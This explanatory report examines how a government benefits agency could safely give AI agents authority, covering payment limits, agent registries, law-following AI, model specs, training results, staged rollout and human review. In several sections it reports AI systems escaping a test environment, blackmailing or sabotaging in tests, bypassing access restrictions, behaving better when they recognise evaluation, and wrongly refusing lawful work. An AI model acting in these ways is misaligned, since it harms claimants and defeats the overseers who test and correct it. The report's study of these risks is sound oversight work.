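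A payment that matches a signed authorisation can still be wrong if the authorisation is out of date. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must make four payments, of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer has approved the original recipients and one possible replacement for each, but will allow only one replacement in total. The payer then replaces the recipient of the 12 units, but the payments fall due before the payment service can verify the change.

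A cap of 12 units on payments to replacements, the lowest that permits the legitimate change, would still let a compromised agent send all 24 units to the wrong people. The agent could pay the 12 units to the old recipient and make the three 4-unit payments to replacements. Allowing only one payment to a replacement reduces the worst case to 16 units. No limit can reduce it further without blocking something the payer approved, because replacing the recipient of a 4-unit payment was also a permitted plan.

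The choice of limit made less difference with other sets of payments. Limiting the number of replacements instead of their value reduced the worst case by 10% to 17% in two sets of tests, and by less than 3% in a third. Waiting removes the risk when the deadline allows a delay. If a claimant changes bank accounts the day before a payment, the agency should hold the payment until it has verified the change.

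### Registries and machine-readable mandates

A bank that receives a signed request may not know whose agent sent it, or whether that person or body had the power to authorise it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that existing tools can identify an agent and confirm its technical permissions, but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it or under what legal authority it acted. They propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person, who could revoke the agent's authority. Software would check each act against a machine-readable legal document, taking account of the law in force at the time.

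Others have proposed simpler registries. AI Frontiers describes one that would work like a licence plate, linking an agent to a responsible person without revealing that person's identity in every transaction. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) suggests three tiers of registration. The highest would require a surety bond, which guarantees that money is available if the agent causes harm. According to DLA Piper (2026), a US discussion draft called the AI AGENT Act would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted providers and of the agents that people choose to act for them online.

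None of these public registries is in operation, but an organisation can build a private one now. The joint guidance recommends listing the organisation's own agents and their permitted roles, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't on the list. Products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID already manage agents' identities. The legal layer is much less certain, and Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation and a formal threat model among their open questions.

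Automatic referral of reserved decisions is closer to ordinary practice. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, which always stops the work at a fixed step, from an escalation, which the agent starts when it determines that it needs help. A reserved decision needs a checkpoint because an agent that wrongly determines that it doesn't need help won't escalate. At the benefits agency, the software that sends letters would pass every refusal of a late claim to an official, and the claims system would be unable to send a refusal itself.

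This works because the software can easily detect a refusal of a late claim. A standard such as "good reason" is harder to code because checking it would take another model.

### Where limits stop helping

Limits are software too, and they can fail. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and attacked another company's systems, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agency should regularly try to send a forbidden payment to see whether the bank rejects it.

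Tighter limits also leave more work for people. If the agency cut its hourly cap to $100,000, the agent could send only $2.4 million of the $3.6 million due each day. The remaining $1.2 million, or 2,000 payments, would go to officials, and if each could check 100 a day, the agency would need 20 of them. They would probably start approving payments without checking them, or ask for a higher cap. A cap somewhat above the amount paid in the busiest normal hour is better than one so low that staff get used to overriding it.

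One organisation's limits also cannot protect a market in which many firms' agents sell at once, so Breeden has raised the possibility of market-wide halts.

The more basic weakness is that a cap restricts the size of payments without testing whether they are right, so it stops fast losses well but slow ones poorly. Suppose the claims system misreads a rule and awards everyone $100 too much. The agent pays out $175,000 an hour instead of $150,000, every payment matches a signed award, and the total stays below the hourly cap. After 30 days the agency has lost $18 million, six times the loss in the original calculation. Even a monthly budget set 10% above the forecast would not run out until the 29th day.

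Limits on payments don't protect a claimant whom the system wrongly refuses, because a refusal involves no payment. The agency could add a limit that holds all refusal letters when the number of refusals that day is unusually high. That might catch a sudden fault, but it wouldn't identify which refusals were wrong, and a system that had refused the same eligible people since its first day would never trigger it.

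## Training the system to obey the law

Suppose a minister's adviser tells the benefits agency to hold back claims from three towns that voted for the opposition. A payment cap would not prevent this, because the agency would be paying out less than usual. If 500 officials decide the claims, the adviser needs many of them to go along, and any of them could refuse or call a newspaper. If an AI system decides the claims, one person can add a sentence to its instructions, and the claimants depend largely on whether the system has been trained to refuse.

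O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose to make that kind of refusal a legal requirement.

### The duty to refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents. It would also require people who build or deploy agents, at least in high-stakes settings, to design them to comply. Such an agent works loyally for its principal, the person or body it acts for, but refuses to break the law on the principal's behalf. They call the opposite an AI henchman, an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so helps its principal and it expects to get away with it.

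The agent would have duties but no rights, so it would not become a legal person. It would not have to obey every law perfectly. The proposal gives priority to central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, which covers compensation for injuries and other wrongs. It leaves open whether an agent may sometimes do something that could turn out to be illegal. Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating a few statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read a statute and reason about it.

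The duty comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An employee must generally follow an employer's instructions, but only lawful ones. Courts won't enforce a promise to commit an unlawful act, and an employee who commits one on orders is still personally liable. These rules depend on whoever carries out the instruction having legal duties too. When software replaces the employee, that check disappears unless someone builds it into the software.

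The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 about a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of its penalties. Gemini 3 Flash behaved somewhat like this man in the purchasing experiment, where a small and unlikely fine made it less compliant. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to act as if they had what H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, which means treating a legal rule as a reason to act regardless of the penalty. They argue that designers can aim for this behaviour whether or not a model has attitudes.

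### When a government gives the orders

The case for giving AI systems a duty to obey the law is strongest in government, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials from lawsuits. Human officials have their own reasons to refuse unlawful orders, including the fear of prosecution. American soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders, and civil servants have a right to refuse them, though its extent is unclear. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. Replacing them with AI systems that follow unlawful orders would remove that obstacle.

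O'Keefe and colleagues also give a smaller example. A prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The prisoner insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue the warden for violating a constitutional right, and the state will probably pay the damages, even if nobody can sue the state itself. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might get nothing, because the relevant statute only allows suits against a "person", the medical staff acted on a forged note, and the state is immune.

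The example relies on a state with unusually strong immunity, and a legislature could close the gap by accepting liability for its AI systems. But compensation would not restore the prisoner's sight. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore keep AI agents out of such posts until someone has demonstrated that they rigorously follow the law, much as a felony conviction usually keeps people out of the FBI. They don't rule out banning AI agents from government altogether, but they doubt it would be wise, because the public would lose the benefits, regulators may need AI to supervise other AI, and rival countries might not adopt the same restriction.

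### What "obey the law" leaves open

Law-following AI is part of a wider field called legal alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides this field into three kinds of work. One concerns the content of the law. For instance, an agent that markets a product would make no fraudulent claims, whether or not fraud law technically applies to software.

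Another approach uses lawyers' methods of reasoning for cases that no rule clearly covers. If a flood delayed a claim, the benefits system could compare the flood with the hospital stays and bereavements on the agency's published list and give the official a reasoned recommendation. Researchers are already building collections of past decisions to guide models in this way.

The last kind uses legal structures as a blueprint for making AI systems reliable and trustworthy. The benefits agency does something similar when it has one system award money and another pay it out, which resembles the separation of powers.

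Training a system to obey the law is attractive because legislatures make law in public and voters can replace legislators, whereas a private company usually decides which values to train into a model. Kolt and colleagues present legal alignment as a minimum that other safety work should build on. They also list design choices that an instruction to obey the law leaves open.

| Choice | Options in Kolt and colleagues | A sensible choice for the benefits agency |
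|---|---|---|
| Whose law applies | That of the place where the system, developer, deployer or user is | The agency's own country, wherever the servers are |
| Which areas of law | Private law, public law | Benefit, constitutional, discrimination, privacy and criminal law |
| How to interpret it | By its text or by its purpose | By its text, with an official deciding when the purpose points the other way |
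| How much certainty | A probability or a formal guarantee | A measured error rate for judgements, a guarantee for payment limits |
| How to enforce it | Technical measures or legal sanctions | Refusal by the system, and liability for the agency |

### What developers have written down

An agency rarely trains its own model, so it inherits most of these choices from the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave.

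OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists the Spec's five values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Instructions follow a chain of command in which OpenAI sets the outer limits, the organisations that build on the model direct it within those limits, and users direct it within the limits set by both.

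*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the AI commentator thezvi, reports that the update left the fixed prohibitions, or red lines, unchanged. The top level of the chain of command, where only OpenAI can give instructions, now puts more emphasis on violations of applicable law. Users can explicitly override principles at the user level, which is the lowest binding level, and the defaults below it give way to context. OpenAI moved the principle about controlling side effects down to the user level, so an agency that wants its payment agent to avoid side effects should say so in its own instructions.

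Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character. It absolutely prohibits a few things and leaves most other decisions to the model's judgement. thezvi thinks OpenAI's update widened this difference.

The two companies also treat abuse of power differently. Anthropic's absolute prohibitions include helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. For less extreme cases, the constitution uses much the same argument as O'Keefe and colleagues. People who grabbed power have needed many others to cooperate, so Claude should refuse to help, even if Anthropic orders it to. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude has to consider how someone is gaining it, whether courts and elections can still check it, and whether it depends on secrecy. OpenAI's red lines instead name particular abuses, such as persecution, mass surveillance and eroding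 participation in civic life.

This is again a choice between rules and standards. A deployer can test fairly easily whether a model helps with mass surveillance, which is on OpenAI's list, but someone could take power illegitimately without doing anything on that list. Anthropic's standard covers more, but an agency can't look up in advance what Claude will consider illegitimate. The adviser's order about the three towns is far less serious than a coup, so a benefits agency depends more on how the model handles ordinary lawbreaking.

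Both documents describe what the companies want. OpenAI accepts that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes.

### How well the training works

In the tests described earlier, models differed greatly in whether they refused unlawful orders, and some that had a target to meet broke rules without being ordered to. Telling a model to follow the law was not a reliable remedy.

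Training can do better than this. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked with Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. Their tests gave it a goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different material and repeated the tests. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

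| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of the model behaving well in similar situations | 15% |
| About the same amount, with fuller ethical reasoning in the answers | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of that improved material | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on advice gave the most encouraging result because the training material looked so little like the tests. The material showed the model advising human users who were tempted to break a norm or evade oversight, whereas in the tests the model itself was tempted and could act. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

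If a model is trained on near copies of a safety test, a buyer who sees only its score on that test may think the model is safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near copies of a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of such documents persisted through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred behaviour.

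In a test of research sabotage, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. This matters to any government that gives its system a name, as Albania did with Diella. Newer models may not have this weakness, but an agency should test its system under the name it will use.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about unlawful orders. They measured blackmail and sabotage, whereas an instruction to hold back claims from three towns looks like routine administration. The researchers also warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded it.

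*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is more pessimistic. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, reported in December that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which found that some methods carry over and others don't. A deployer therefore can't assume that a provider has used methods that carry over, or that they worked in the deployer's own field.

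Incidents outside the laboratory tests support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved the websites of American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but an AI agent administering benefits would spend much of its day submitting forms and fetching records, so small lapses could add up.

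### Unclear laws and unjust ones

Lawyers disagree about what many laws require, but a model still has to act. O'Keefe and colleagues say that an agent could look up the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The benefits system could refuse instructions that are clearly unlawful and pass doubtful ones to an official.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises a harder version of the problem. An agent that follows the letter of the law will find loopholes, as with the ten-day limit on benefit decisions. One that follows the spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the disputes about values that obeying the law was supposed to avoid. This is a good objection to the idea that law is an easy target for training. It is weaker against a narrow duty, because nobody needs a theory of values to see that it is wrong to hold back claims based on how a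 town voted.

A law-following agent would also apply an unjust law. Some officials under bad governments have quietly lost files or warned people, and a perfectly obedient system would do neither. Requiring the agent to follow constitutional law helps where the constitution protects people and courts enforce it, but not where a regime has rewritten it. Anthropic tries to address this by having Claude look beyond current law when judging whether power is legitimate. Kolt also worries that, in the longer term, AI agents may shape the laws that are supposed to bind them.

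### Obedience that lasts only as long as the test

A model may follow the law only when it appears to be under evaluation. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance" and cites experiments in which capable models recognised an evaluation and adjusted their behaviour to pass. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents will not follow the law by default, but Hernandez Delgado argues that they give no technical reason to think obedience to law is easier to train than any other value. That criticism seems right. The case for choosing law is that it is more legitimate than other values, but the training problem is much the same.

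Hernandez Delgado proposes a benchmark designed to detect models that defect in some contexts, training that makes lawful conduct part of how the model describes itself, and monitoring after deployment. But monitoring is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

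### Who gets a veto

If a model can refuse a minister, the company that trained it has some power over an elected government. Under OpenAI's chain of command, a government department that builds on GPT ranks below OpenAI. Conflict between governments and their suppliers has already reached court. In March 2026, an American judge granted a preliminary injunction in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (thezvi, *AI #162*).

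The best answer is that a law-following agent enforces limits set by the legislature and the courts, not the company's preferences. A minister who thinks the agent has misread the law can ask a court, and the company should have to accept the ruling. This answer doesn't cover refusals based on the company's own view of legitimacy, so public agencies have a reason to prefer legal grounds for refusal wherever the law is adequate.

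Officials can also carry out a lawful order themselves if the system refuses it, but this becomes harder as agencies lose staff. If the benefits agency has dismissed most of its 500 officials, a model that wrongly refuses to apply a new statute could stop payments across the country. The agency therefore needs a fallback, such as a second provider or enough trained staff to handle urgent claims.

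### What to ask the provider to show

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that governments should verify that agents obey the law, even when someone instructs them not to, before giving them power. The benefits agency could ask its provider for the following:

1. **Refusals in the agency's own field.** The provider should test unlawful instructions about benefits, including some that look like routine paperwork and some that appear to come from a minister.
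2. **Behaviour without an order.** Some tests should set a target that the system can meet only by breaking a rule.
3. **Results on unfamiliar cases.** The provider should disclose whether it trained the model on anything resembling the tests, and give results for cases that differ from its training.
4. **Wrongful refusals.** The model should apply a lawful but unpopular change, such as a cut in the allowance. If it wrongly refused to process 1% of claims, 100 a day would go to officials, enough work for five people.
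5. **Signs that the model recognises tests.** The provider should report how often this happens, whether behaviour changes when it does, and what it found by examining the model's internal activity.
6. **The actual configuration.** The tests should use the same model version, name, instructions and tools as the agency will, and the provider should repeat them after every update.
7. **Conduct after a refusal.** The system should stop, record the instruction and alert a named official outside the chain of command that issued it. It should not take countermeasures of its own.

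None of these tests would rule out a hidden loyalty to the provider, so separate checks are needed on the people who control the model.

The number of tests matters as well. If a model refuses an unlawful instruction in all of 300 independent runs, the agency can be about 95% confident that it would obey fewer than 1% of such instructions. But a standing instruction applies to every claim it covers, so obeying a single unlawful one could delay thousands of payments. The agency should also use software that blocks any change to the system's instructions until two named officials approve it, at least one of whom doesn't report to the minister's office.

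## Testing the system and widening its authority in stages

The benefits agency can't learn from a provider's test results how often the system will decide the agency's own claims wrongly. It has to find that out before anybody depends on the decisions, so it should give the system authority in stages. It starts with an impact assessment, a written study of whom the system could harm and how. It then tests the system on past cases. Next, the system decides live claims alongside the officials, but its decisions don't take effect. If the results are good, the agency gives the system authority over a small share of claims, and later over more. After each change of model, the agency repeats part of the sequence.

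### What the law requires before use

Too many American state leaders ask how to use an AI system before deciding whether to use one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026). An impact assessment is the natural place to make that decision.

Canada has the most mechanical version. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. Before using one, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The points from each answer are added up, and the total determines which of four levels the system falls into. Higher levels have stricter requirements, such as outside peer review, and at the top two levels a human must make the final decision.

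The European Law Institute drew on Canada's questionnaire for model rules that any government could adopt. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, quotes a question about whether the effect of a decision is reversible. The answer scores 0 if the effect is easily reversible, 1 if it is probably reversible, 2 if it is difficult to reverse and at least 3 if it is irreversible. The benefits system would get different scores for different decisions, because the agency can correct a small overpayment in a week but can't undo an eviction that followed a wrong refusal. The agency should score the worst decision the system can make.

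An agency that wants the system has a reason to score it leniently. The model rules require the agency to do the assessment itself, but a separate authority appoints experts to check the assessment, and those experts have access to the source code and test data. The public can then comment on both reports. The agency repeats the assessment after six months and every two years after that, or sooner if there are signs of substantial harm. Two years is too long for a learned system, since the provider may replace the model several times in that time.

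The EU's AI Act lists deciding who is eligible for social security as a high-risk use. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems have duties including risk management, data quality and human oversight, as Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* explains. Before first using such a system, a public body must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. It must describe how it will use the system, whom this could harm, who will oversee it and what happens if it goes wrong.

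None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. But the GDPR already requires agencies in the EU to carry out a data-protection impact assessment for automated decisions of this kind.

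On 3 April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Federal agencies must test such a system and assess its impact before using it, then monitor it and keep it under human oversight. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, they had 365 days to document their compliance and must publicly disclose any waivers they grant. That deadline has passed, so a waiver is the first thing to look for when judging a federal system. The memorandum doesn't bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and food stamps, so it would not have covered Michigan's MiDAS.

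### Bank guidance that leaves out AI agents

American banks tested their models under 2011 guidance until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 by the Fed and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC, excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks therefore have no such guidance for testing an agent that moves a borrower's money, although they do have it for a statistical model that predicts whether the borrower will repay.

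Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The new text drops much of the detail on how to test, including how to analyse cases where staff overrode a model. The 2011 guidance also gave detailed advice on keeping the people who check a model separate from those who build it, while the new version puts the rigour of a review above the reviewers' place in the organisation. That is a reasonable concession to small banks but risky for agents, because a team that has spent a year building an agent will want it to pass.

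The regulators said they would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, but such a request collects views and doesn't set a standard. The American Bankers Association welcomed the guidance. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, accepted that the old framework suited language models poorly but objected to removing it without a replacement. It predicted that examiners will still ask banks how they test their agents. A cautious bank can keep useful parts of the old practice, such as a named owner and an independent checker for each model. It also has to test agents together, because one agent's mistake can become another's input.

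### Past cases, then live cases without effect

The benefits agency has years of decided claims and could run thousands through the system in an afternoon. But if the system would have granted a claim that an official refused in 2023, either could be wrong. Experienced officials should therefore decide a sample of the claims again without seeing either decision. The agency should add extra unusual claims and keep the whole set from the provider, so that nobody can train the model on near copies of it.

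Next, the system and an official each decide every new claim at the same time, but only the official's decision goes out. The official must not see the system's answer before deciding. Officials have to decide the 10,000 daily claims anyway, so the extra staff time goes to checking the results. If the two disagree on 4% of claims, 400 a day need a second look, which takes 20 officials. Somebody also has to check a random sample of the claims on which they agree, since both can make the same mistake.

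This stage should last months, long enough to include seasonal work and a new edition of the rules. It still can't show how claimants will behave once they learn which explanations the system accepts. The payment agent needs a different test environment, such as a copy of the bank's software that moves no real money.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's pilots are a detailed public example of widening authority in stages. The state has delegated a doctor's licensed authority to prescribe, which is not a governmental power. A patient who distrusts the app can see a doctor, whereas a benefit claimant has no other agency to go to. But the method of widening authority is much the same in both cases.

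On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began prescribing acne treatments through an app. The patient scans their face and enters their medical history, and the software chooses from eight creams and gels. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne, children or pregnant women. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. From then until the 500th patient, the app prescribes on its own and a physician reviews the prescriptions afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample of prescriptions.

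Accounts differ on the review schedule. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews followed by weekly samples. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes weekly reviews followed by monthly samples of at least 10%.

The company can apply to end advance approval only if physicians agree with the app at least 95% of the time and the app has never missed a "hard stop", a condition that requires it to hand the case to a person. Reaching a certain number of patients is not enough by itself. A severe adverse event returns every prescription to advance review. The state also says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by handing fewer cases to people.

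In an earlier pilot, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines since January 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started, and in April asked the state to suspend it. The state refused because physicians were still approving every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). That was a reasonable response to the concern about risk at the time, but it did not address the failure to consult the board. Nolla met the board before it launched, and a physician the board chose oversees its reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

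In the first five months, Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Medical researchers have pointed out that no public document shows the system can see laboratory results. If it can't, no rule for handing cases to a physician will catch a patient whose blood test results have changed.

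Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. The company says physicians agreed with the AI 97% of the time and there were no adverse events. But in 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If the AI completed all 13, they make up more than 2% of its completed renewals. These concerns are compatible with a report of no adverse events, because an unsafe renewal may harm nobody, or may cause harm that nobody traces back to it.

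Agreement is also an imperfect measure because the physician sees the AI's recommendation before judging it, and because every disagreement counts equally. A system could reach 95% agreement even if its few errors were all dangerous. Utah also requires that the system miss no hard stops, which is a better safeguard, at least against dangers listed in advance.

### How many clean cases are enough

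Suppose a system makes serious errors at an unknown rate p, and reviewers check n cases and find none. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate. The figure of 300 clean refusals in the previous section comes from the same formula.

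| Cases checked, no serious error | 95% upper bound | Serious errors a day at that rate, in 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 500 clean cases can't rule out 60 serious errors a day at the benefits agency. Utah's numbers are more reasonable for acne creams, because the likely harm is a rash and the app has far fewer patients.

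One serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If the agency finds one error in 30,000 cases, it would need about 47,000 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring the bound back to 0.01%.

Short tests are also easy to pass by luck. A system that makes a serious error in 1% of cases has a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without one. If the provider can make a trivial change and retake the test, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 75%. The agency should therefore set the number of cases in advance and publish the failed attempts too.

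The bound should depend on the severity of the harm and on how well people do the same job. The months of running the system beside staff provide error rates for both. If officials wrongly refuse 1% of claims, requiring a rate of 0.01% before the system may decide anything would leave claimants with the less accurate decision-maker for longer.

### When the calculation misleads

The formula assumes that the checked cases resemble those the system will handle later. Utah had to correct a mistake of this kind. It first let Doctronic move on after 250 prescriptions in total, then changed this to 250 in each group of medicines. Under the old rule, a group that made up 4% of requests would have had about ten checked cases. Ten error-free cases are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, while 250 lower the bound to 1.2%. Late claims are 4% of the benefits agency's work, so it should check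 at least 300 of them separately to lower their bound to 1%.

A record can also look clean because the system handed over the hard cases. That is good behaviour, but if managers later tell the system to hand over fewer claims, the old record doesn't cover the extra claims it will now decide itself. Also, 30,000 claims from the same three days aren't really independent. If none of them depended on a certain clause, the test can't show whether the system misreads it.

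Reviewers also miss errors. If they notice only half of the serious ones, finding none in n cases means only that the rate of serious errors is probably below about 6/n, which is 1.2% for 500 cases.

Rare catastrophes need separate treatment. An error that occurs once in 10,000 claims has a 95% chance of not appearing in a sample of 500, but an agency handling about 10,000 claims a day should expect it about once a day. Some failures, such as a fault that refuses every claim at once, don't have a rate per claim. Knight Capital's old trading function did no harm for years until a faulty installation activated it. The agency has to limit the losses from such failures with caps and a way to halt the system, because more clean cases will not rule them out.

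Strictly speaking, the count goes back to zero when the provider changes the model. An update can make a model much worse, as with the GPT versions whose rate of deliberate violations more than tripled. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, warned that a company in Utah might change its tool significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's refill agreement, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), requires written approval for changes to the company's proposal and safety protocol. An agency's contract should also name the exact model version, so that an unannounced update counts as a breach.

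The hardest problem is a model that recognises tests and behaves better in them, because its test results don't show how it ordinarily behaves. Increasing the number of test cases from 500 to 30,000 only measures the good behaviour more precisely. Running the system alongside staff on real claims helps, because the claims need not reveal whether its decisions will take effect. The agency also has to remove other clues, such as instructions that mention a trial. Unannounced checks after launch help too. None of these measures would expose a model that behaves well until it meets a particular trigger.

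### A schedule for the benefits agency

In this example, a serious error is one that wrongly costs a claimant at least a month's allowance. Officials still make every decision to refuse a late claim, at every stage.

| Stage | What the system may do | What it must achieve to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Nothing | No serious error in 3,000 claims that officials decided again |
| Beside staff | Record decisions that have no effect | Three months, with no serious error in the last 30,000 claims |
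| Limited authority | Grant 500 on-time claims a day | Two months in which officials check every award within a day |
| Wider authority | Grant or refuse 2,000 on-time claims a day | Three months in which officials check every refusal and a sample of awards |
| Full mandate | Decide everything the mandate allows | Officials check 300 random claims a day for as long as it runs |

The system gets authority to grant claims before authority to refuse them, because a wrong award is usually easier to correct than a wrong refusal. But claimants who are overpaid rarely complain, so officials have to look for those errors themselves.

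The daily check of 300 claims takes 15 officials. If an update raised the rate of serious errors to 1%, the first day's sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one. How often the agency checks matters more than the percentage it checks, because with a monthly sample, even a much larger one, 300,000 decisions might go out before anyone looked for errors.

Once a new model has passed the comparison on past claims described earlier, it should record what it would decide on live claims while the old version continues to decide them. Officials examine the claims on which the two differ and a sample of the rest. This works only if the contract requires the provider to keep the old version running for several months.

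After a serious error, officials should go back to approving the affected type of claim in advance until the agency finds the cause, as happens in Utah after a severe adverse event. If a fault affected every claim, this would take all 500 officials, which is another reason not to dismiss most of them once the system reaches its full mandate.

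## Arranging human review that catches errors

Even after the benefits system has its full mandate, officials check 300 of its claims a day. This protects claimants only if the officials notice the errors, and research suggests that people who supervise machines often miss them.

### Three kinds of review

A reviewer can approve each decision before it takes effect (a human in the loop), watch the system and intervene when something looks wrong (a human on the loop), or examine a sample of decisions afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human over the loop, who sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance.

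| Kind of review | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | A wrong refusal, before the claimant gets the letter | Patterns that show only across many cases |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | A sudden jump in refusals or payments | An error that has been there since the first day |
| Samples afterwards | A steady error, and how common it is | Rare errors, and wrong decisions outside the sample |

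Approval suits reserved decisions, such as refusals of late claims, because it is the only arrangement that can stop a single bad decision in time. But an approver sees cases one at a time, so someone also has to review their combined effect. Santoro imagines a city whose AI platform gradually moves infrastructure spending towards districts that already do well. No single decision is clearly wrong, so an official who approved each one separately would find nothing to object to.

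### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call automation bias. It leads them to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag (errors of omission). In a 1999 aviation experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

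Green and Chen (2019) gave people case files on criminal defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the score did not make decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap. Green (2021) gives a more favorable account in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, writing that algorithms' advice can improve people's accuracy, but that people usually depart from it in the wrong cases.

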